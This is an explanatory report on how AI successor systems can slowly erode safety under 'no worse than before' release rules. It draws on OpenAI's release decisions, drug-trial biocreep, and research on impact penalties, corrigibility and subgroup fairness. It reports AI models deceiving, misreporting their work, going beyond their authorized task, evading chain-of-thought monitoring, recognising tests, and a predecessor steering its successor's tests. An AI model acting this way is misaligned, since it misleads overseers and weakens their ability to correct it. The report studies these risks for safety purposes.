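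OpenAI responded by promising to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as potential reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only a proxy measurement or a tester's judgment and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try certain models early and comment on them, and list a model's known limitations in future announcements. OpenAI had expected this update to be fairly subtle and hadn't announced it in advance.

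In its first statement, OpenAI also attributed the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback. The company said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should reduce flattery that users tire of, but not flattery that they come to depend on.

Any new model will feel slightly off to some tester, so a company that blocked every such release would rarely improve its product. A workable rule might resemble Airbnb's escalation process and have an expert's unease prompt a closer look before anyone decides whether to launch. If OpenAI had followed up its testers' comments with even a simple test for sycophancy, it might have had a number to weigh against the favourable ones.

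### GPT-6.1 Astra and the model that followed it

In September 2026, OpenAI made the opposite choice and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October for use in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking with the user. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* relays a statement by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations.

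Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was difficult to get a model to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. These goals can conflict because an agent that never gives up will sometimes get past an obstacle that was there for a good reason. Training for persistence may therefore have made the model more likely to exceed its limits, but OpenAI had not yet established the cause.

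Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to find the root cause, reward the correct behaviour in further training and use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. If that training targets the failed evaluations too closely, better scores on them will be weaker evidence of better behaviour.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model for complex professional projects. In the system card, the safety report it publishes with a model, OpenAI compares it with GPT-6 Astra, the previous public version. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that the new model performed similarly on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles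 out of reports on its work. OpenAI also found that the model was less resistant to jailbreaks, attempts to trick a model into helping with something it should refuse. OpenAI responded by changing when the model refuses high-risk requests, which thezvi says partly solved the problem.

| Release | Main warning before launch | Evidence in its favour | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some testers felt its behaviour was slightly off | Good automated evaluations and A/B results | Released, then withdrawn |
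| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations | Better at finishing complex tasks | Shelved |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | More likely to omit known obstacles from its reports | Similar on most alignment evaluations and more capable | Released |

The new rules of 2025 may not explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, because the case differed from GPT-4o's in other ways too. GPT-6.1 had failed scored tests, while the warning about GPT-4o was only an impression, so the later case doesn't show whether OpenAI would now block a model on a tester's judgment alone. OpenAI was also under much more pressure when it shelved GPT-6.1. In July 2026 its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and other incidents had followed.

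The release of GPT-6.2 shows that OpenAI doesn't require a successor to be at least as good on every alignment measure. Shortfalls in two areas, one of them honest reporting, had helped stop GPT-6.1, and GPT-6.2 was still worse than GPT-6 on one aspect of honest reporting. People at OpenAI approved this tradeoff. The remaining decline may have been small, or they may have thought the improvements elsewhere were worth it.

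### What can block a release now

OpenAI's firmest published rules concern the most severe risks. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with a "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, the same requirement also applies during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and a board committee oversees the decisions, but OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the group's recommendations, so they decide whether a model has met this apparent floor.

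In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* kept those rules as its foundation and explained how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. It covers risks including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A severe version of the GPT-4o problem might count as manipulation, though ordinary flattery probably wouldn't.

Newer requirements apply well before release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day it shelved GPT-6.1, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that a model needs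 a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to outside users. Reviewers decide whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access.

Judging protections in combination is more flexible than setting a floor for each. A model that reports its work less honestly might still pass if OpenAI monitors it more closely. This works only if the protections fail independently, and some don't. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. According to system card passages quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring in some tests. The hospital would make a similar mistake if it accepted a weaker safety score because of better incident reporting, when the new schedule left nurses no time to report incidents.

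Outside OpenAI, the evidence is thinner. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025 version) lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the developer can put safeguards in place, but stresses that each company's policy is different. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying a 24 November Axios report, says that Anthropic had delayed one stage of training to strengthen safety and tightened its evaluation rules. It also reports OpenAI's statement that its safety requirements could delay releases. Neither company had announced a general halt. These decisions concern particular models, so they don't show that either company would block a release over an everyday harm such as sycophancy.

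Even a strict blocking rule depends on the tests behind it. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* reports OpenAI's view that fixed tests help compare model generations and find regressions but cover only known risks and some settings. Models can also recognise a test and adapt their answers to score higher. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and thezvi argues that similar scores may therefore hide a decline. That worry is reasonable, but tests can also make a model look less safe than it is. RBC-Ukraine mentions OpenAI research on a related tendency, "metagaming". It found that the models that metagamed most obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

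OpenAI now supplements its fixed tests by observing models in real use and having AI agents search for failures. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, will also get access to its internal models and systems. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. In early 2025, a reviewer with that task could have pointed out that no release test measured sycophancy, even though staff were discussing it.

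## What happens over many replacements

OpenAI compared each of the last two Astra models with an earlier version of GPT-6. A floor can hold in every such comparison and still fail over a long series of replacements, because each successor can use up the permitted margin again.

Suppose the hospital lets each new system score up to 1 percent lower on safety than the system it replaces. If every successor uses the whole margin, the safety score after n replacements is

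5 × 0.99ⁿ

After 20 replacements the score is 4.09, a loss of 18 percent, even though every system met its floor. With a margin of 2 percent, the score would be 3.34. A hospital that installs an update every month would reach 20 replacements in under two years.

Successors won't always use the whole margin. But the throughput-only successor always has a use for the resources it can take from safety, so its reductions in safety add up over many replacements. If successors were as likely to improve safety as to reduce it, the changes would mostly cancel out.

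The total loss is much easier to detect than the loss from any single replacement. The number of patients a test needs falls with the square of the loss it must detect, so finding a drop of 18 percent takes about 1/330 as many patients as finding a drop of 1 percent. The hospital benefits only if it still compares new systems with the first one.

### Biocreep in drug trials

Drug researchers call this problem biocreep. When a treatment for a serious disease already exists, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical, so researchers test whether a new drug is non-inferior to the existing one. Drug B may be slightly worse than drug A, and drug C slightly worse than drug B. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, regulators typically want a new drug to preserve at least half of the older drug's effect. Three replacements that each preserve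 exactly half would leave an eighth of the original effect.

In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated how often this would lead to the approval of ineffective drugs. Each simulated series had one trial against a placebo, followed by ten non-inferiority trials. Patients on the placebo suffered the bad outcome at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the first drug. A drug counted as ineffective if the placebo rate was at most 1.1 times the rate for that drug. They ran 1,000 series for each combination of assumptions.

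| Assumption about the trials | Highest share of series that approved an ineffective drug |
|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant | 6.0% |
| Effects vary at random from trial to trial | 13.3% |
| Effects decline steadily | 16.3% |
| Effects decline and the analysis ignores uncertainty about the older drug | 48% |

These are the worst results in each group. When effects stayed constant and the new drugs were about as good as the first on average, ineffective drugs almost never passed.

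Declining effects do so much damage because nobody measures the new drug against a placebo. Researchers estimate its benefit by adding two numbers:

benefit over placebo = benefit over the older drug + the older drug's past benefit over placebo

If the older drug now works less well than it used to, the second number is too high. The hospital would make the same mistake if it showed that a successor matched its predecessor but relied on old records as evidence that the predecessor was safe. Those records might describe younger and healthier patients than the hospital treats now.

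Another of Everson-Stewart and Emerson's simulations is closer to AI development because the average quality of new drugs depended on the current standard drug. Each new drug tended to be slightly worse than the one before. In one case with declining effects, this raised the share of series that approved an ineffective drug from zero to 23 percent, even with a correct analysis. AI successors also often inherit a lot from their predecessors. For example, OpenAI planned to use GPT-6.1's base model for later versions.

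A trial can also make two treatments look more alike than they are. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10 percent of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. If nurses quietly went back to the old rota on bad days, that would have a similar effect on the hospital's test.

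One remedy is to keep using the original evidence. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine prevention drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the older drug's original placebo trials. Another remedy is to test several options at once. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids biocreep by comparing several treatment lengths in one trial, when researchers might otherwise shorten treatment a little in each of several trials. The hospital could likewise test gaps of 11, 10 and 9 hours between shifts in one trial, with the original gap as the control.

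### Which earlier system to compare with

A rolling baseline is the latest system's performance, a fixed baseline is the first system's, and a best-so-far baseline is the highest level any system has reached. Suppose the safety score rises from 5 to 6 with the second system and falls to 5.94 with the third. If a new system may score up to 1 percent below the baseline, the fourth system needs at least 5.88 under a rolling baseline, 4.95 under a fixed one and 5.94 under a best-so-far one.

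In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) compared similar rules for AI software that detects a disease. They tracked the software's sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). An update could pass if it improved at least one of these and lowered neither by more than 5 percentage points.

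In the first simulation, each proposed update raised one measure by 1.25 points and lowered the other by 2.5, and the measure that rose alternated from one update to the next. Two updates in a row therefore left both measures 1.25 points lower, even though each update could look like a fair trade. In the second, proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. In another, every proposal was 4 points better on both measures than the software in use.

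| Rule for approving updates | Steady decline: final sensitivity (%) | Ups and downs: final sensitivity (%) | Large improvements: average sensitivity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 | 68.2 |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5 | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9 | 74.9 | 77.9 |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8 | 79.9 | 75.3 |

In the first simulation, the rolling baseline allowed biocreep, while the fixed baseline prevented nearly all of it. In the second simulation, the fixed baseline did badly because the first version of the software was weak, so once the software had improved, later versions could lose most of that gain and still pass.

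Comparing each new version with every approved version worked well in both cases, and it is close to using the best version so far as the baseline. It was slower to accept large improvements, partly because Feng and colleagues combined it with stricter statistical tests to limit the number of bad approvals. It also failed when conditions changed so often that the ranking of the versions kept reversing. Average sensitivity was then 68.7 percent, compared with 71.2 percent for never updating. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic rule in between.

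Another drawback of best-so-far baselines is that a record is partly luck. If ten systems all have a real safety of 5 and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.2, their highest score will average about 5.3. With no margin, an equally safe eleventh system has only one chance in 11 of matching the record. A hospital can reduce this problem by raising the baseline only when a new test confirms the gain.

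Matching a past record can also be too expensive. If one system raised safety to 7 in a quiet year, every later system would have to spend 49 of the hospital's 100 budget units on safety, even if the board would rather treat more patients.

A fixed baseline can become outdated and block improvements. If patients are frailer than they were ten years ago, perhaps no system can match the old incident count, even one much safer than the system in use. Better reporting can cause the same problem. Suppose staff using a new electronic form report twice as many of the incidents that occur. The count rises although care hasn't changed, and the form would fail a floor based on the old count.

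It is therefore better to compare each successor with the original system than with the original's old score. The hospital could keep the original software running on a few wards and compare its results with the successor's on current patients. This costs money and exposes some patients to what may be a worse system. Running the original software on current data without acting on its output is cheaper, but it can't show how staff and patients would have responded to the software's schedules.

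A hospital could also use two baselines, requiring each successor to come close to the latest system and never fall below the first system's floor. In the earlier example, the fourth system would need 5.88. This still permits slow losses after a gain. Starting from a score of 6, successors could each give up 1 percent for 19 replacements before reaching the fixed floor. The board could prevent this by raising the fixed baseline whenever it decides a confirmed gain is worth keeping.

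Some of OpenAI's rules already use fixed baselines, but for dangerous capabilities rather than quality. In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI judges how much a model would help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat by comparing the model with the tools available in 2021. If the baseline were instead the previous model, each new model might add only a little, and none might ever cross the threshold.

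The same framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI says it would do this only if the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and that it would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but they make the required protection depend partly on what competitors do.

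### Adding a floor after the loss

A dimension without a floor can fall far in one replacement, and the lower level then becomes the starting point for the next. The balanced successor with two floors cut staff rest from 5 to 1. If the hospital then adds a floor for rest with a rolling baseline, the floor only prevents rest from falling below 1, so every later system can keep the nurses exhausted and still be "no worse" than its predecessor.

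A fixed baseline would set the floor at 5, but only if someone had measured rest under the old software. The hospital may be able to work out past rest from building entry records. If it can't, it has to choose a level without knowing how much rest the nurses lost. The hospital therefore has good reason, before it switches off the first system, to measure more dimensions than it plans to protect.

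Restoring the old level is also harder than keeping it would have been. With a budget of 100 and both other floors in place, returning rest to 5 means cutting patients treated from 7 to 5. By then the hospital may have promised shorter waits, and patients who lose their places will object. The board could instead raise the floor as capacity grows.

Product releases carry the same risk. If OpenAI compares its next model only with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the next model is just as likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, the comparison will show no decline.

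### Removing a dimension from the list

An organisation can also change which dimensions it protects. The beta version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion. The April 2025 version tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion.

OpenAI said it now tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools make possible, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the problems it raises need solutions across society. The company said it would deal with persuasion by other means, including investigating influence operations and banning the use of its products for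 political campaigning or lobbying.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi criticised the revision for downgrading important risks and warned that OpenAI's published list of changes was incomplete. But the revision also gave AI self-improvement its own category, and by May 2026 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covered harmful manipulation.

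This case shows that a protected list can shrink for reasons that many people would find acceptable. OpenAI announced the change and gave its reasons. Nothing in the framework suggests that the company dropped persuasion to get a particular model released or that an AI influenced the decision, so the case is not evidence of boundary gaming. But after the change, a successor's greater persuasiveness would no longer trigger this framework's safeguards.

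The criteria also require harm to be severe, measurable and hard to remedy, which makes sense for a short list of catastrophes. If the hospital applied a similar test to its own list, staff rest would probably fail, because the harm from tiredness builds up slowly and is spread over many people. Slow, scattered losses like these are also the most likely to accumulate over a series of replacements.

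A hospital that wants to drop a floor could keep measuring what that floor covered for several more replacements and show the results to the board. It could also test each successor against earlier versions of the list of floors. A failure on a retired floor need not block the new system, but the board would see what the shorter list had permitted. Deciding on the list and on a new system at separate meetings would make it harder to remove a floor just because the latest candidate can't meet it.

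### When the older system helps build the new one

AI may increasingly help people build its successors and decide how to test them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of this work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude either led or collaborated with people in more than 90 percent of the work, and it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

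These figures aren't evidence of gaming either, and they don't show how much of the work involved writing safety tests or whether Claude had any say in which dimensions Anthropic protects. But they make it realistic to ask what could happen if a predecessor helped write those tests or choose those dimensions.

The most likely problem requires no bad intentions. Suppose the hospital's present system drafts the tests for its successor. It has never had data on how tired the nurses are, so it proposes tests based on operations, incidents and waiting lists. The successor passes them and later drafts the next set from the same records. Nurse fatigue remains untested in each generation, while the growing number of tests makes the list look more complete. A system that wanted a particular successor to pass could do more damage by recommending that the hospital drop a test as redundant.

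Ordinary monitoring might not catch either problem. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agents took it and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reached a human. Such monitoring can stop an agent from doing something plainly dangerous, but it would probably mistake a reasonable-sounding proposal to drop a test for normal work.

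People therefore need to review changes to the list themselves, but they may not have enough time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more. A list of protected dimensions is much shorter than the code for a new model, so people could check every change to the list even if they can't read all the code. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data so that they can verify its safety practices. The evaluators could compare the current list with earlier ones and ask which person or AI system proposed each removal.

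## Protecting what nobody listed

Reviewers can find dimensions that someone removed by comparing the latest list of floors with earlier ones, but this doesn't help with dimensions that everyone overlooked. If nobody at the hospital has ever thought of measuring nurse fatigue, it won't be on any of the lists, so reviewers won't notice that it's missing. Researchers have proposed several ways to protect such things without naming them first. Most of this work consists of proofs and small simulations.

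### Locking everything until someone releases it

The hospital could reverse the default of a partial floor and hold every dimension at its present level until someone releases it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show why this would help. Suppose an AI has to hold constant every attribute that its objective ignores. Let J be the attributes in its objective, K the others, and K₀ the levels at which the others started. The objective is the person's own utility U, with the others fixed at those levels:

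objective(J) = U(J, K₀)

According to their Proposition 2, this objective equals the person's true utility in every state where K has not changed, so any gain the AI makes is a real gain of the same size.

Suppose better forecasting raises the hospital's budget from 100 to 110, and a lock lets the successor change only the number of patients treated. The score for patients treated rises from 5 to 5.92 while the other three stay at 5, for a total of 20.92. On the same budget, the balanced successor with two floors and a target of 7 reached a total of only 20.32 and cut staff rest to 3.32. But at the original budget of 100, the lock permits no change, because treating more patients always takes resources from something else.

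A literal lock also forbids improvements, so the successor couldn't lengthen the nurses' breaks even if that had no downside. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make an AI avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Any new schedule changes thousands of small things, such as who works with whom, so the hospital needs some way to allow the harmless changes.

### Asking what may change

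*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that asks its user what it may change. In the paper's example, a robot has to cross a building and turn off a switch. It knows that it may change some features, such as its own position, and that it must not change others. It doesn't know whether it may dirty the carpet, move the boxes or open the doors, so it does none of these until the user says it may.

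Asking about everything would exhaust the user, so the robot works out which answers could affect its plans. A feature is relevant if the robot's best plan under some possible set of permissions would change that feature. In the example, the carpet, two boxes and one door are relevant, but a third box is not, because no sensible route involves moving it.

The robot then chooses a limited number of features to ask about. Let u(Q, C) be the value of its best safe plan after it asks about the features in Q, if the user would in fact allow changes to the features in C. The robot picks the Q that minimises

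max over Q′ and C of [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)]

where Q′ is any other set of questions of the same size. This is the most the robot could regret its choice of questions, whatever the user turns out to want. In 1,500 simulated layouts with ten carpets each, this method's advantage over cheaper ones was largest when many features were relevant and the robot could ask about only a few. Finding the best questions can take exponentially long as the number of relevant features grows. A cruder search makes the questions less useful, but it doesn't make the robot less safe, because the robot still changes nothing without permission.

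The method assumes that the robot already has a safe way to reach the switch. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops this assumption. Staying still is always safe but useless, so the robot asks questions until it either finds a safe plan that achieves the goal or proves that none exists.

One of their examples fits the hospital well. Suppose the successor has two plans for treating more patients. Both need shorter gaps between shifts. One also needs evening operations, and the other needs weekend operations. The board has a 50 percent chance of allowing shorter gaps and a 60 percent chance of allowing each of the others. If the successor starts with the permission it is most likely to get, it asks 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the gaps first cuts this to 1.7, because a refusal rules out both plans.

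This default protects any dimension the board never considers, whereas a partial floor leaves it exposed. But every answer the board gives is an endorsement and can go wrong in the same ways as any other. A board that allows "shorter gaps between shifts" hasn't said how short, and a successor that optimises only throughput will shorten them as far as it can. Permission to shorten gaps to ten hours but no further is itself a floor. Zhang and colleagues recognise that users may want to permit only certain values, which increases the number of possible questions.

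A harder problem is that the robot can ask about the carpet only because someone included carpets when describing the building to it. In their later paper, Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot already has the right features and that the user understands them. If nothing in the hospital's records shows that experienced nurses teach junior colleagues, the scheduler can't lock that teaching or ask about it.

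*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) argues that designers can't identify every such side effect in advance and that an agent can't minimise a side effect it is unaware of. It proposes that people change the agent's surroundings. For example, if a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, people can change the room to protect the rug without altering the robot's behaviour. Similarly, once somebody noticed that the teaching had stopped, the hospital could give an experienced nurse a permanent teaching post outside the AI's schedule.

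### Penalising side effects

Impact penalties discourage large changes of any kind, so designers don't have to list the harmful ones. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give an agent this reward at each step:

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. An agent making an omelette will still break eggs, because the reward exceeds the penalty, but it will walk around a vase rather than knock it over to save a few seconds.

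Their measure of d, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to all possible states:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The sum runs over all N states s. R(x; s) is 1 if the agent is already in s and falls with the number of steps the agent needs to reach s from x. In the undiscounted version, R is the probability of ever reaching s. If a change puts 300 of 1,000 states permanently out of reach, d is 0.3.

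Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, measures the loss or gain in what the agent could achieve. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals. Q_i(s, a) is the best total the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

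R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / ΣQ_i(s, ∅)

Suppose the hospital's successor has three auxiliary goals on which it could score 10, 10 and 20 if it did nothing. A schedule that drives out experienced nurses would change these scores to 6, 10 and 14. The total change is 10 out of 40, so with λ at 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the penalty is about 0.17. The successor will adopt the schedule only if the benefit is larger than the penalty.

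The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people value. Turner and colleagues made each goal by giving every state a random value, and five such goals were enough to prevent side effects. So few were enough because losing a useful resource tends to hurt many goals at once. A hospital without experienced nurses, for example, is worse at nearly everything, including things nobody has listed. If success on different goals were unrelated, Turner and colleagues would have needed an enormous number of random goals before one happened to protect the right thing.

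The choice of baseline matters as much here as it does for floors. If an agent compares the world with its starting state, it has a reason to prevent any change, including changes that other people make. In Krakovna and colleagues' simulated restaurant, such an agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer eating it. If the agent instead compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it may undo its own good work. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt then put the vase back, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. A scheduler with this baseline might take patients off the waiting list, get credit for it, and then put them back on.

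Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems, but the agent then has to predict the delayed effects of its actions. Turner and colleagues tested several variants of their method in five simple worlds, along with the full version, which makes this comparison.

| Method | Leaves the crate movable | Avoids hitting a person | Leaves the off-switch working | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Doesn't block others |
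|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Attainable utility, decreases only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Attainable utility, full method | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The full method penalises increases in the agent's abilities as well as decreases. If it penalised only decreases, an agent could disable its off-switch without penalty, since staying on lets it achieve more. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with the same design choices, so the table doesn't show that auxiliary goals are better than counting states.

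The main weakness of these penalties for a hospital is that they measure lost options more than suffering. The undiscounted form of relative reachability penalises only irreversible changes, so the successor would incur no penalty for exhausting nurses this month if it could restore their normal breaks next month. Attainable utility preservation might impose some penalty, but the amount would depend on what the successor could still achieve and might have little to do with how tired the nurses were.

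It is also unclear what "doing nothing" means for a scheduler. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a self-driving car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, so an agent judged against that baseline isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if the scheduler's inaction means that nobody books any operations, almost any schedule will look harmless. The hospital would do better to use the old software's schedule as the baseline, but it would then have to predict the results of that schedule. This would include predicting resignations six months away, whereas the planning agents in Turner and colleagues' tests looked nine steps ahead with perfect models of their worlds.

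Setting the penalty weight, λ, is easier. In Turner and colleagues' simulations, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task, and side effects returned when λ was too small. They suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Exact relative reachability scales badly because it requires a calculation for every pair of states, or 100 million for a world with only 10,000 states. Auxiliary goals need far fewer calculations, but a random goal can't protect informal teaching if the successor's description of the hospital leaves teaching out. Penalties can also miss effects that a system produces through another agent.

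### Safety rules that outrank the task

If the penalty for damage is finite, a big enough gain on the task can outweigh it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) prevents this by ranking five objectives. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi's agent puts deference to people first, then keeping the off-switch accessible, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The low-impact rule extends attainable utility preservation to agents that can't see everything, and checks whether a step can be undone.

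The ranking comes from large gaps between the objectives' weights. Suppose an AI can earn at most 1 point from the task, and the smallest breach of the low-impact rule that matters scores 0.2. If the rule has a weight of more than 5, the penalty for that breach is larger than any possible task reward. This works only because the task reward has an upper limit, which Nayebi's design requires.

Nayebi proves that the agent is corrigible in a one-round model where a person may switch it off. He also proves an upper limit on the probability that an agent that acts repeatedly and creates other agents will break any safety rule, even when it has learned the rules imperfectly and plans imperfectly. But he proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent that an attacker has modified will ever stop being corrigible. It is feasible to check this over a limited period, so a hospital could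 repeat the check at intervals.

This ranking would stop a successor from trading its off-switch for more operations, which is an advantage over a weighted penalty. It does less for the nurses, because lost rest that the hospital could restore next month may pass the low-impact check, and the task at the bottom of the list can use anything that passes. The hospital could add staff rest as a sixth objective, but that would mean listing it, as with an ordinary floor.

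### Groups that nobody named

Harm can also go unnoticed within a dimension that already has a floor. Suppose the hospital requires fair access by age and by district, and that patients form four groups of equal size. Half of each group received treatment under the old software, but under the successor everyone in two groups does and nobody in the other two does.

| Share of patients treated | North | South | Both districts |
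|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 65 and over | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All ages | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every figure in the margins is still 50 percent, so the successor passes both checks while excluding half of all patients. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party. The survey cites evidence that common methods for making algorithms fair often equalise results for each attribute while leaving large gaps between combinations of attributes.

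Subgroup fairness closes the gap by applying the requirement to a large class of groups, such as every combination of recorded attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 59,048 such groups, too many for a board to inspect, but an algorithm can search them for the worst violation. The survey describes a game in which a Learner proposes a system, an Auditor finds the group it treats most unfairly, and the Learner adjusts. The process provably converges on the best fair mixture of systems.

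The Auditor's search is the difficult part. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) proves that it is about as hard as finding a rule, from a given class, that predicts the system's decisions somewhat better than chance. In the hospital, age alone or district alone predicts those decisions no better than a coin toss. A rule that predicts treatment for under-65s in the north and refusal for everyone else is right 75 percent of the time, which exposes the exclusion. Finding such a rule is intractable in the worst case, but ordinary machine learning methods often find one.

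Small groups are harder to protect. A common version of subgroup fairness multiplies each gap in treatment by the group's share of the population and limits the result. In the table, each group's score is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. If the hospital completely excluded a group that made up 1 percent of patients, the score would be only 0.005. Tightening the limit would help, but the hospital would soon run out of data. With 40,000 patients a year and ten attributes, the 1,024 most specific groups would average 39 patients each.

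Multicalibration extends the same idea to predictions. Suppose the successor predicts each patient's risk of complications and uses it to decide whom to treat. Its predictions are calibrated for a group if about 20 percent of the members it places at 20 percent risk have complications. Now suppose the true risk is 10 percent in two diagonally opposite groups in the table and 30 percent in the other two. A prediction of 20 percent for everyone would be correct on average for each age band and each district, but wrong for all four groups.

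A multicalibrated predictor must be accurate, within a set tolerance, for every group in a chosen class and at every level of predicted risk. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that such a predictor exists for any collection of large groups and need only be slightly more complex than a description of the groups. Multicalibration would stop the successor from excluding a large group in the class because it had overestimated the group's risk. It wouldn't guarantee equal access if the groups' risks really differed, so a hospital that wanted equal access would also need subgroup fairness.

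Both methods still depend on the class. If the hospital doesn't record who cares for a disabled relative at home, no combination of its attributes will identify carers who can't attend at short notice. The methods also extend a floor only across groups of people. An audit of patient access doesn't measure staff rest. The hospital could, however, run a similar audit on nurses' hours to find out whether night staff with young children were losing the most rest.

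### Changing the list as conditions change

A hospital could also start with an incomplete objective and keep correcting it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model how much improvement this can guarantee when a person sees the whole state of the world at regular intervals and then either gives the AI a new objective or switches it off.

Without further assumptions, it guarantees none. An AI might make a small gain on its objective by destroying a huge amount of something else before the next review. Under their Proposition 3, the safest choice against such an AI is to switch it off at once, for a gain of zero.

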